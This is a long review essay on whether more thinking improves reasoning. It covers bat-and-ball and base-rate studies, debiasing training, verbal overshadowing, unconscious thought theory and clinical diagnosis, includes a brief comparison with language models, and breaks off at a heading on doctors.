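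Whether people reconsider the right answers depends on where their feeling of rightness comes from. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, found in two experiments that the speed of the first answer predicted how right it felt, both for base-rate problems and for "if … then" arguments. Speed is often a sensible guide, because people answer quickly when they know something well, but it is a bad guide to a lure, which is designed to come to mind fast. According to *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014), the ease of producing a biased answer may create a strong intuition that it is correct.

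This explains why, in Bago and De Neys's results, people who were right both times and people who were wrong both times were all very confident in both answers. A correct intuition and an incorrect one can feel much the same. People who followed advice to stop and think whenever an answer felt doubtful would catch some errors, but they would miss most of those they were sure about.

### What the second answer adds

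Much of the gain between the first answer and the second may be recovery from being hurried rather than a benefit of deliberation. In the Stroop study, people who answered only once, at a normal pace, got 93 percent of the conflict trials right, the same share as people who answered twice got right on their final answers. Across all of Beucler and colleagues' trivia questions, people who answered once with no time limit got 64 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the final answers in the two-response experiment.

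Isler and Yilmaz also found no advantage in the two kinds of two-response experiment they included in their comparison of methods. The second answers contained fewer lures than the first, but no fewer than the answers of the control groups, who solved each problem once in their own time. In one of the two versions, people also made more errors of other kinds than the control groups, even at the second attempt. Perhaps they misread the problem in the rush and didn't reread it properly.

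These comparisons support the method, because they suggest that people do not stick to a bad first answer just to look consistent. But like most of the experiments on thinking time, they provide more evidence about the harm done by hurrying than about any benefit of thinking for longer than usual.

It isn't certain that the corrections come from deliberation in the strict sense. When Bago and De Neys kept the memory load on during the second answer, people corrected about as many base-rate errors as before. If those corrections had needed working memory, the load should have made them rarer. But every experiment had so few corrections that Bago and De Neys did not draw a conclusion from this.

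Deliberation can still help people whose first answer was right, because it can give them a reason to believe it. Someone with a hunch that the ball costs 5 cents can check that the two prices fit the problem. The answer stays the same, so an experiment that counts right answers won't detect the benefit. But the person can now explain the answer to someone who is equally sure of 10 cents, so the other person can check each step and the two have more to discuss than how confident they are.

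## Experiments that point out the error or teach the rule

Most people who give the lure give it again even when they have unlimited time to think. If they repeat it only because they have no reason to doubt it, a warning should be enough to correct them, since anyone who can subtract can show that 10 cents is wrong. Meyer and Frederick tried warnings and much stronger hints in the 59 studies they published in 2023.

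### Warnings, hints and the answer itself

In five of the studies, Meyer and Frederick randomly assigned 3,219 people to see the bat-and-ball problem with or without a warning. According to the Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), 13 percent answered correctly without a warning, compared with 23 percent of those who read "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". Other warnings changed the share of correct answers by anywhere from a 9 percentage point drop to a 17 point rise.

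In eight more experiments, with 7,766 people, the researchers told some participants outright that 10 cents is not the answer. When this hint appeared next to the answer space, the share of right answers was 17 to 23 percentage points higher than in the control group. When it appeared after people had answered and they could change their minds, the gain was 16 to 22 points. Even so, nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents, according to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*.

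Two further versions used a total of $110 and a difference of $100, so the ball cost $5. In one, Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. In the other, they wrote that the answer is $5 and asked people to enter the number 5.

| What people read with the problem | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13% |
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23% |
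| 10 cents is not the answer | 17 to 23 points above the control group |
| Consider whether the answer could be $5 | 31% |
| The answer is $5, please enter 5 | 77% |

Copying a 5 takes no arithmetic, so the 23 percent who failed probably include people who weren't reading. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn’t Easy To Overcome* reports that 18 percent still answered $10, as they would if they had stopped reading at the question mark. The economist who wrote Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) would have liked a version that paid for right answers, in case some people were joking, but doubts that joking explains the results.

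Inattention can't explain all the errors. If the same 23 percent ignored the suggestion to consider $5, at most about 40 percent of the people who read it (31 out of 77) gave the right answer.

Meyer and Frederick divide people by how they respond to the hint that 10 cents is wrong. The "reflective" solve the problem without the hint, the "careless" solve it once they see the hint, and the "hopeless" can't or won't solve it even then. Advice to slow down is most likely to help the careless, but there may not be many of them. The NESS's *Intuitive and Analytical Thinking* (2023) reports that 76 percent of people answer 10 cents without any prompting. A gain of 16 to 22 points would then mean that only about a quarter of the people who give that answer are careless, though these figures come from different samples.

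### Checks that come out nearly right

The warnings may have done so little because people who check the answer of 10 cents can get the check wrong too. In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer describes an experiment he ran with Frederick. They told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and had others work out the prices from the bat-and-ball problem. Most of the second group arrived at the same prices. Everyone was then asked whether the two prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices thought so, but three-quarters of those who had worked them out argued that they did.

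Poor subtraction can't explain this, because people who received the prices would then have made the same mistake. Some participants may have defended their answer without believing it. Either way, they misjudged a sum that almost anyone else could have marked correctly.

Meyer and Frederick propose that people check an intuitive answer only approximately. Prices of $100 and $10 differ by $90, which is close enough to the required $100 to pass. To test this, they made the price difference in the problem smaller. If the total stays at $110 but the bat costs only $60 more than the ball, the easy subtraction gives $50 for the ball and $60 for the bat, which differ by $10 instead of $60. The algebra is no easier than before (the ball costs $25), but the intuitive answer is obviously wrong. As the required difference shrank, people slowed down, and the share of right answers rose from 14 to 57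 percent.

This would also explain why Frederick's respondents did so much better on the problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Subtracting 13 from 37 gives 24 cents for the bagel, which leaves only 13 cents for the banana, even though the banana is supposed to cost more.

A change of wording can even make the easy calculation the right one. In another of Meyer and Frederick's problems, 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, and people have to give the rate for men and women combined. Most people average 10 and 30 and answer 1 in 20. With equal numbers of men and women, the answer is 1 in 15, because 3 of every 30 men and 1 of every 30 women smoke, or 4 people in 60. Only 7 percent got this right. When the wording was "3 in 30 men" instead, averaging the 3 and the 1 gave 2 in 30, which is 1 in 15, and 49 percent got it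 right. They did not need to be more careful, because averaging now gave the right answer.

Approximate checks are sensible when a 10 percent error does no harm, but they can be expensive. Meyer gives the example of borrowing $100 and repaying $10 a month for a year. The repayments total $120, which looks like 20 percent interest, but the effective annual rate is 41.3 percent because the borrower repays most of the money long before the year ends. Meyer predicts that many people would stick to 20 percent even after hearing this explanation.

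### When people know they are wrong

Accounts of correction often assume that people who notice an error will go on to fix it if they can. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, argue that people first decide whether fixing it is worth the trouble. They borrow a formula from research on mental effort, called the expected value of control:

EVC(*c*, *s*) = Σᵢ P(*x*ᵢ | *c*, *s*) × v(*x*ᵢ) − cost(*c*)

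Here *c* is the effort a person might make, *s* is their situation, and each *x*ᵢ is a possible outcome, such as a right or wrong answer. The value of making the effort is the sum of each outcome's probability times how much the person values it, minus the cost of the effort.

Suppose someone knows their answer is wrong and thinks another minute would give them a 60 percent chance of getting it right. A right answer is worth 20p to them and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the extra minute's effort is as bad to them as losing 5p, trying again is worth 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 7p, so they should try. If they are tired and the effort is as bad as losing 15p, trying again is worth 12 − 15 = −3p. It is also worth −3p if the effort is only as bad as losing 5p but they think they have just a 10 percent chance of success (2 − 5). In the last two cases, it is sensible to leave the error alone. Sirota and colleagues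 call such people "rationally irrational", because keeping an answer that breaks a rule of reasoning serves their own goals.

In five online experiments with 5,908 people in total, participants solved problems with a lure, or tempting wrong answer, then unexpectedly got another chance to answer. In one problem, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are named Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. The lure for the fifth name is Nunu, but the answer is Mary. In the second and third experiments, people also had to sort ten words by their numbers of letters and vowels each time they changed an answer.

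| What people knew at the second attempt | What the researchers added | Errors corrected without it | Errors corrected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their earlier answer | 10p for each right answer | 13% | 16% |
| That the lure was wrong | 10p for each right answer | 23% | 27% |
| Only their earlier answer | The extra task | 21% | 18% |
| The right answer and the reason for it | The extra task | 95% | 85% |
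| The right answer and the reason for it, with the extra task | 20p for each correction | 84% | 94% |
| That they had been wrong, with a counting task competing for their time | 40p for each right answer | 35% | 39% |
| That they had been wrong | 30p for the right answer | 50% | 73% |

Rewards raised the share of errors people corrected and costs lowered it, as the formula predicts. But several of the effects were small, and information usually mattered more. Learning that the lure was wrong raised correction by about 10 points, while 10p raised it by 3 or 4. (The huge effect of the explanation is no surprise, because it contained the answer.)

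People's reasons for leaving errors uncorrected also show that it matters whether they know about them. In the second experiment, Sirota and colleagues asked people who had left at least one error uncorrected to rate several reasons from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, people mostly said their answer had not been wrong, rating this reason above 6. The time it would take was the top-rated reason, at 4.2, only among people who had seen the explanation and faced the extra task. The formula can cover people who believe they are right, since they expect to gain nothing by changing their answer. But they are keeping an error they haven't recognised, which is different from deciding that a known error isn't worth fixing.

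A second look without feedback can even do harm by making people more confident while most of their errors remain. In the first experiment, people who got no feedback corrected only about one error in seven, but their confidence on the problems they had initially got wrong rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

The extra-task experiments also provide little evidence about reasoning itself, because people could already see the right answer and were deciding whether to bother selecting it. Sirota and colleagues recognised this and designed the last two experiments so that people had to find the answer themselves. In one, people had 40 seconds to split between a word problem and counting the letter A in a grid of 100 letters. Paying them for the word problem instead of the counting raised correction from 31 to 39 percent, while paying them for the counting instead raised counting accuracy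 from 30 to 53 percent. Extra effort reliably improves counting, but it helps much less when somebody doesn't know how to reach the answer.

The reward made a bigger difference in the final experiment, where people who could earn 30p chose to spend 32 seconds on the second attempt, compared with 26 seconds for the others. That experiment used a single problem, very similar to the one about Mary, and anyone who rereads it carefully can find the answer in the first few words.

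### Explaining the rule

People who can't find the answer need more than a hint or a reward. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, tested a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem. The explanation gave the correct answer, 5 cents, noted that many people think it is 10, and showed that 10 cents makes the total too high while 5 cents fits. It included no algebra and no shortcut such as "halve your first answer".

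In Boissin and colleagues' main study, people solved bat-and-ball problems with new objects and numbers before and after training. These problems used a two-response format, with a cognitive load and an eight-second limit on first answers. During the training, everyone tried three more problems, but only a randomly chosen half read an explanation after each. The researchers excluded nine people who said they had seen the original problem before and answered it correctly, leaving 90.

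Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, did the same with 101 people and base-rate problems. They thought people might resist an explanation that contradicted a stereotype more than one that contradicted their answer to an arithmetic problem. In one problem, a brave person comes from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. The researchers explained that firemen may be braver in general, but some businessmen are brave too, and with so many more of them in the group, the person is more likely to be a businessman.

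| Problem | Group | First answers right, before and after | Final answers right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | Explanation | 8% → 54% | 15% → 63% |
| Bat and ball | No explanation | 5% → 11% | 6% → 12% |
| Base rates | Explanation | 27% → 75% | 54% → 86% |
| Base rates | No explanation | 40% → 46% | 60% → 70% |

Both groups improved, so the effect of the explanations is the difference between their gains. For the bat-and-ball problem, the effect was about 40 percentage points on first answers and slightly more on final ones. For base rates, it was 42 points on first answers and 22 on final ones. An earlier bat-and-ball study with only two explanations found smaller effects, 18 points on first answers and 25 on final ones. These gains are much larger than those from slowing people down or paying them. Still, about a third of the people who received the bat-and-ball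 explanations got the problems wrong throughout.

In a similar study in the 2022 paper, explanations also helped people solve conjunction problems like the one about Linda. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, combined all three kinds of problem in a one-hour session for 147 native French speakers, about half of whom received explanations. Immediately after the training, most of those who had received explanations solved the problems correctly at the first attempt. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 135 had a university degree, so the results extend the finding to another language but not to people with less education.

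Some of the benefit of training lasts. Two months after the main bat-and-ball study, 34 of the 47 trained people took another test with new problems. They got 52 percent of final answers right, compared with 12 percent before the training and 66 percent just after it. The share of first answers they got right fell from 58 to 40 percent over the two months. Boissin and colleagues also report that the effects on base-rate and conjunction problems lasted at least two months.

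People might have learned to halve the lure without understanding why. Boissin and colleagues tested this with a new problem, in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The lure is 60 cents, and halving it gives the wrong answer of 30 cents, because one ball costs 15 cents. The trained group's final answers improved by 27 points, compared with 8 for the untrained group, which means many of the trained people had learned more than to halve the lure. But the gain was much smaller than on ordinary bat-and-ball problems, and people the training had not helped became more likely to halve the lure.

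### Practice and feedback without an explanation

People learn far less from repeatedly solving the same kind of problem without feedback than from having it explained. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem, mixed with easier ones, and never told them whether they were right. Thirty-eight (61 percent) mostly gave wrong answers from start to finish, and 14 (23 percent) gave the right final answer from the first problem on. Only 10 (16 percent) began with wrong answers and then worked out the solution, always before the twentieth problem. In the main bat-and-ball study, more than half of the people who read three explanations switched from wrong answers to right ones.

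Those of the 62 who found the solution usually did so while thinking about their second answer. They typically corrected themselves once, and from then on their first answers were right too. Of the 14 who solved the first problem, only 5 gave correct first answers from the beginning, and most of the others corrected themselves at least once before their first answers became reliable. This supports Meyer and Frederick's doubts about how many people solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively when they first meet it. In CUHK Business School's article, Meyer also objects that many of the "intuitive" solutions in earlier research came from people who had already met several versions of the problem.

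Telling people only whether they are right gives them a reason to look again but doesn't help them find the rule. Sirota and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback made people take longer and improved some people's reasoning. They also describe a 2019 study by Bago and others, who asked people for a second guess at the bat-and-ball problem and ruled out their original error. The new guesses were closer to 5 cents, but no more of them were exactly right. This feedback can be enough for a problem like the one about Mary's father, where people only need to reread the question, but it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know another way to work out the price of the ball.

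### How training changes people's answers

In the main bat-and-ball study, training mostly improved people's first answers. The share of problems that trained people got right both at first and after thinking again rose from 6 to 52 percent, while the share on which they corrected a wrong first answer rose only from 7 to 10 percent. Psychologists have commonly assumed that this kind of training teaches people to stop and override the lure, but in that case trained people should still give the lure first and then correct it more often. On the base-rate problems, corrections became less common after training. Nearly half of the people who improved on those problems had already been able to reach the right answer by thinking again, and after training they gave it immediately.

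Boissin and colleagues also found no evidence that training made people more careful in general. If it had, people should have done better on other problems with a lure. One such problem asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (second, though many people say first). Another is a version of the widget problem with carpenters and chairs. People who had read the bat-and-ball explanations improved no more on these than people who hadn't. The base-rate explanations did not help with conjunction problems either. Each study included only a few such problems, so the studies may have missed small benefits.

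Meyer would probably not call the trained answers intuitive, because he distinguishes an intuition from the quick use of a learned strategy. Eight seconds is long enough for a little arithmetic, although cognitive load makes it harder. Either way, trained people no longer seemed to need extra time to correct themselves. A step-by-step explanation can therefore work even if the reader never repeats the steps, because it changes which answer comes to mind. Following the explanation while reading it probably still takes deliberate thinking.

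Training may also have made some people better at noticing their errors. In the main bat-and-ball study, people who still gave wrong first answers after reading the explanations were about 30 points less confident in them than in right answers to no-conflict problems. Before the training, the gap was 5 points. Among wrong final answers, it was only 11 points. Some people may have used the extra time to dismiss justified doubts, though the 30-point and 11-point gaps do not cover exactly the same answers. The base-rate study showed only a weak trend in the same direction.

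None of these studies trained another group to check its answers, so they can't show which kind of training is better. A habit of checking might carry over to unfamiliar problems, where knowing how to work out the price of a ball wouldn't help.

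## Tasks on which more thinking makes answers worse

Having to explain their answers in writing helped people slightly on CRT problems. But psychologists have reported that people do worse on some other tasks when they give reasons, put a memory into words or think hard about a choice. At least one of these findings held up in a large replication, but one of the most famous did not.

### Giving reasons for a preference

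Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams of varying quality. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the other half wrote about why they chose their degree subject. Ben Newell and David Shanks describe the results in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader), an extract from their book *Open Minded*. The ratings of students who wrote about their degree correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings, but the correlation was only 0.11, or almost no agreement, for students who analysed the jams.

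The proposed explanation is that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how tart or chunky a jam is, and then give those features too much weight.

Newell and Shanks question whether thinking was to blame. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to recall each taste, and their memories may have blurred. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to be conclusive. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit the reasons they had just written, in case someone checked them for consistency.

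Expert opinion is also an odd standard for taste, since a student can like the jam that experts rank last without being wrong. Wilson and Schooler's second study, in which 243 students chose between college courses, has a similar weakness. Students who analysed their reasons, or who rated every feature of every course, ended up further from expert opinion than those who did neither.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, people's own satisfaction with their choice. Students who gave reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later than students who chose without giving reasons. Wilson and colleagues accept, though, that changing one's mind after giving reasons may be good, since the new opinion could be better informed.

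Giving reasons seems to reduce accuracy more than taking time does. In an experiment by Nalini Ambady, people judged teachers from short video clips, and those who had to report their reasons were less accurate than the rest. People who gave no reasons were about equally accurate whether they answered immediately, after a delay or after a distracting task.

### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

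Later researchers mostly found smaller effects, and journals had probably favoured the positive results. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and a plan they had fixed in advance. By mistake, the plan had people describe the robber straight after the video and then spend 20 minutes on a crossword. The experiment they meant to copy had put the unrelated task first. One of the laboratories noticed, and 22 teams ran the experiment again in the intended order. The mistake turned out to be useful, because the order mattered a great deal:

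| Order of tasks after the video | Cost of describing the robber, 1990 | Cost in the replication (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, unrelated task, lineup | 22 points | 4 points (1 to 7) |
| Unrelated task, description, lineup | 25 points | 16 points (12 to 20) |

In the intended order, describing the robber reduced accuracy in all 22 laboratories, by 11 to 29 percentage points, so the effect is real. It is less clear that people's memory got worse. The robber was always in the lineup, but people could also answer that he was not there. When people who had described him got the answer wrong, they were more likely than the others to say he was absent and less likely to accuse somebody else. Describing him may have made them more cautious. If caution led 10 of every 100 witnesses to say "not present" when they would otherwise have picked the robber, accuracy would fall by 10 points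 even if they remembered his face as well as before. The same caution would protect innocent people in a lineup without the robber, but the replication included no such lineup.

Alogna and colleagues also can't say how much police should worry that describing a suspect makes a witness worse at identifying him. Witnesses rarely describe a suspect immediately after the crime or see a lineup immediately after describing him. Swapping the order of the description and the filler task changed both delays at once, so the replication doesn't show which one matters.

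In their review of this research in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) note that the interference from verbalizing does not extend to material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, or to logical problems.

Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks reported in 1993 that people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence. People solve insight problems by dropping a mistaken assumption. In one, a steel pyramid balances upside down on a $100 bill, and the task is to remove the bill without disturbing the pyramid. People assume the bill must stay intact and look for ways to slide it out, but the solution is to destroy it.

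The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence about faces. In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 comparisons covering many kinds of task and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to accuracy. Having to explain one's thoughts tended to improve it.

### Distraction and complex choices

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them. In a typical experiment, people read about four fictional cars, one fact at a time. After the facts disappear, some people think about the cars for a few minutes while others solve anagrams, and then everyone chooses a car. In one experiment, 60 percent of the distracted people chose the best car, compared with 25 percent of those who had deliberated, which is the rate expected from choosing at random.

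According to Dijksterhuis's unconscious thought theory, people can consciously consider only a few facts at once, but their unconscious thought has far more capacity and keeps weighing the options while they are distracted.

Critics questioned how experimenters defined the "best" option. Experimenters usually counted each option's good and bad features, sometimes giving a car's cupholders the same weight as its fuel economy. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers asked people how much each feature mattered to them, most people chose the option that their own answers favoured, whether they had deliberated, done another task or chosen at once. Payne and colleagues also objected that the deliberating group had to think for unnaturally long.

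Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, found no clear advantage for distraction among 98 Australian students. He then pooled 17 experiments. Only five had found a statistically significant advantage, and those five had the largest effects but the smallest samples. Supporters of the theory answered in 2011 with a larger meta-analysis, which put the average advantage at about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argued that whether the advantage appears depends on conditions such as how the experimenter presents the facts and what kind of puzzle provides the distraction.

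In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) set up those conditions and tested 399 psychology students in Amsterdam. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. For each choice, they saw 48 facts about four cars or four apartments, with each fact shown for two and a half seconds. The best option had 9 good features out of 12, and the worst had 3. The students chose the best option 58.2 percent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 percent of the time after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that the results were 7.8 times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the kind of effect its supporters had reported.

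The experiment also suggests that Payne's objection, that people were made to think for too long, is unlikely to explain why deliberation looked so bad in the earlier experiments. Half the students could stop deliberating when they were ready, and they took only 23 seconds on average. They did no better (56.9 percent) than students who had to wait the full three minutes (59.4 percent). Small samples are a better explanation. Nieuwenstein and colleagues collected 61 results, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, 4 significantly favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The 12 came from the smaller, less precise studies. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.02 after correcting for negative results that researchers had probably left unpublished. Such corrections involve guesswork, but this result matches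 the large experiment's.

Deliberation did not lead to better choices either. In the experiments reported in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious*, people who chose as soon as the last fact disappeared did better than chance. They had probably formed an opinion while reading, and more thinking could add little once the facts were gone. Someone buying a real car can go back to the list. None of these experiments tested anything like Benjamin Franklin's advice to spend several days writing the points for and against a decision in two columns.

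### Defending a first answer

Deliberation can also make people surer of a wrong answer. Wason and Evans based their 1975 proposal about rationalisation on a version of the card task with a negative rule, such as "if a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other". The correct cards are then the A and the 3, which the rule mentions, and most people chose them. They said they were looking for a card that would break the rule. Without the "not", people again tended to choose the cards the rule mentioned, which was now a mistake, and said they were trying to show that the rule was true. Anyone who understood the need to look for counterexamples would have looked for them both times, which suggests that the explanations came after the choice.

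Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people are bad at criticising their own reasons because reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. On their theory, people easily find reasons for what they already think and seldom examine those reasons closely, but they are more demanding when someone else tries to persuade them.

Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016. People gave arguments for their answers to some reasoning problems, then assessed arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong. So they could find mistakes that they had not looked for in their own work. The same may be true of the people who insisted that $100 and $10 differ by $100 after working out those prices themselves. If Mercier and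 Sperber are right, people will catch more errors by arguing with someone who disagrees than by thinking longer on their own.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan applied a similar idea to politics. If people reason to defend the beliefs of their political group, the best reasoners should be the best at defending them. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) summarise the evidence for this view in *Fake news, fast and slow*. Highly numerate people are more likely to be polarised over climate change and gun control. When Kahan and colleagues varied whether information suited people's politics, the judgements of more numerate people also changed more. In a 2013 study, Kahan found a similar pattern among people with high CRT scores.

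Most of this evidence comes from comparing different people, so it can't show whether deliberation itself makes their views diverge. Numerate people may follow politics more closely, for example, and so know better what their own side thinks.

### True and false headlines

Bago and colleagues tested the effect of deliberation with a two-response experiment. They asked 1,012 online participants whether each of 16 headlines taken from social media accurately described something that had happened. Half the headlines were true and half were false. Half suited Republicans and half suited Democrats. About 600 participants answered twice, the first time within seven seconds and while remembering a dot pattern. The rest answered once, in their own time. Another 623 people did the same task with headlines that had no political slant.

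If people use deliberation to defend their political identity, a second look at headlines should make them more willing to believe those that suit their party and less willing to believe the others, whether or not they are true. But if deliberation corrects mistakes, people should become less willing to believe false headlines, whichever party they suit.

The results clearly supported correction. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, thinking again cut the odds that somebody believed a false headline by about a third and left belief in true headlines almost unchanged. People believed more of the headlines that suited their own party, but the estimated change in this gap after thinking again was almost exactly zero. The margin of error rules out a change of more than about a fifth in the odds.

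Like the other two-response experiments, though, this one mainly shows that hurrying people makes their answers worse. People who answered once, at their own pace, did at least as well as people who answered twice. Those who answered once did slightly better on neutral headlines and those that went against their party, so some of the people who answered twice seem to have stuck with a hasty first answer. Nobody had to think for longer than they wanted to. The participants also believed few of the false headlines to begin with, so the sample may have missed the people who are most easily taken in.

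Kahan's results and those of Bago and colleagues may both be right, because the tasks are so different. Someone judging a headline mostly has to decide whether it is plausible. People judging statistics can accept them at a glance if they like the conclusion and check them carefully if they don't, and numerate people will find more faults when they check. Bago and colleagues give good reason to doubt that deliberation generally makes people more partisan, but they did not test this on numerical evidence.

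### Misleading rules and a comparison with language models

Explaining can also make people look for a rule that doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Joseph Jay Williams and others, in which people learned to sort vehicles into two groups. One feature indicated the right group most of the time, but people had to learn the exceptions individually. Those who had to explain why each vehicle belonged in its group learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept trying to apply the general rule. In another experiment, explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true made people worse at recognising the contradiction.

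Liu and colleagues tested language models, with and without written reasoning, on six tasks on which psychologists had reported that verbal thinking hurts people's performance. Reasoning also hurt the models on three of the tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent. All six models that tried to recognise faces scored lower, though for one of them the drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o also needed an average of 12.5 passes through a list of vehicles to learn which group each belonged to, compared with 2.9 when it answered directly. The models differed from people on the other three tasks. Reasoning often helped models spot contradictions, mostly helped them choose between apartments, and made no reliable difference to a problem about tilting glasses of water, on which people do better by imagining the movement than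 by reasoning in words. Liu and colleagues suggest that these differences arose because the models had learned more logic than the human participants, could reread all the facts about the apartments, and had no experience of handling a glass. Models and people may not actually differ on the apartment task, however, because the Amsterdam experiment gives little reason to think that deliberation harms people's choices.

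Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still find tasks on which reasoning makes newer ones worse. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models did worse than other models at inferring unusual hidden rules in games. According to *SyntaxBench* (2026), switching reasoning on lowered one model's accuracy on tasks about individual letters from 95 to 89 percent but hardly changed another's. Comparisons like these depend on stopping the model from reasoning in one condition, but *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models write out their reasoning even when the user asks for only the answer. On a set of competition maths problems, one commercial model seemed to gain 2.7 points from reasoning when the researchers just asked for only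 the answer in the comparison condition, but 16 points when they cut the answer short after a few words.

### When thinking is likely to hurt

Schooler proposes that putting thoughts into words does harm when it brings in a kind of thinking that doesn't suit the task. This explanation fits most of the results, but it predicts little unless someone can say beforehand which tasks those are. The experiments suggest some more specific warning signs.

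The best-supported explanation for why more thinking makes some answers worse is that they depend on something people can recognise but not easily describe, such as a face and probably a taste. Thinking in words is also risky when most cases follow a simple rule but the exceptions matter, because explaining the cases draws attention to the rule.

Being asked to justify an answer is also a sign that more thinking may make it worse, especially if nobody will challenge the justification. Explaining an answer to a CRT problem is safer because the explanation has to fit the numbers in the question, whereas someone explaining why they prefer one jam has nothing similar to check their explanation against.

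Having to work from memory is a weaker sign that more thinking will make answers worse. In the experiments with cars and apartments, thinking about facts that were no longer on the screen seems to have neither helped nor harmed.

The bat-and-ball problem has none of these features unless someone is asked to defend the wrong answer, 10 cents. Its numbers stay in view, and a single rule relates them. Many real decisions combine both kinds of task. Someone choosing between two apartments, for example, can safely work out the rent and travel costs on paper, but should be more careful about writing down why one feels like home.

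## Evidence from doctors and chess players

Most participants in the experiments on thinking time had little practice at the problems. Doctors and serious chess players have years of practice in their fields, which can make the right answer intuitive. Their quick answers should therefore contain fewer errors for deliberation to catch, though missing a disease matters more than getting the bat-and-ball problem wrong.

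### Two explanations of diagnostic error

Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind within minutes of meeting a patient. As Mamede and Schmidt (2017) explain in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, something about the patient matches a disease or a past patient that the doctor remembers. This recognition is largely intuitive. In a deliberate step, the doctor then checks the diagnosis by looking for findings that do or don't fit. Recognition can be extremely fast. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, radiologists who see an image for a fifth of a second can detect abnormalities with about 70 percent accuracy.

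Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, argues that many diagnostic errors come from intuitive biases that the doctor fails to catch. One is availability bias, in which a doctor who has recently seen a disease diagnoses it again in a patient who has something else. Another is premature closure, in which the doctor stops considering alternatives too early. *The complex phenomenon of dysrational antibiotics prescribing decisions in German primary healthcare* summarises Croskerry's 2009 model, in which a doctor starts with intuition if they recognise the illness and with analysis if they don't, but either kind of thinking can override the other. Croskerry recommends teaching doctors to notice when a bias is likely and to make themselves consider other diagnoses.

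Geoffrey Norman, a Canadian researcher in medical education, thinks errors mostly come from missing knowledge. He, Pelaccia and colleagues make the same case in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, where they argue that intuition draws on remembered patients and deliberation draws on formal medical knowledge, so either can fail when the knowledge is missing. For example, a doctor who has never learned to tell two diseases apart will confuse them even when reasoning slowly.

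If Croskerry is right, doctors should make more errors when rushed and fewer after being taught about biases. Norman's account implies instead that experience should matter a great deal and a little extra time should make hardly any difference.

Reviews of past diagnostic errors have not settled whether they come more from biased reasoning or from gaps in knowledge. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) write in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* that cognitive factors contribute to about three quarters of diagnostic errors. In internal medicine, the usual fault seems to be putting information together wrongly rather than lacking knowledge. But reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may see biases they would not otherwise have seen. Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested this with cases in which two diagnoses were equally likely. Experts on diagnostic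 error hardly agreed about which biases the doctor had shown, and they found twice as many when the doctor's diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same. A more recent review, *Augmentation or erosion*, concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a comparable degree.

### Telling doctors to be quick or careful

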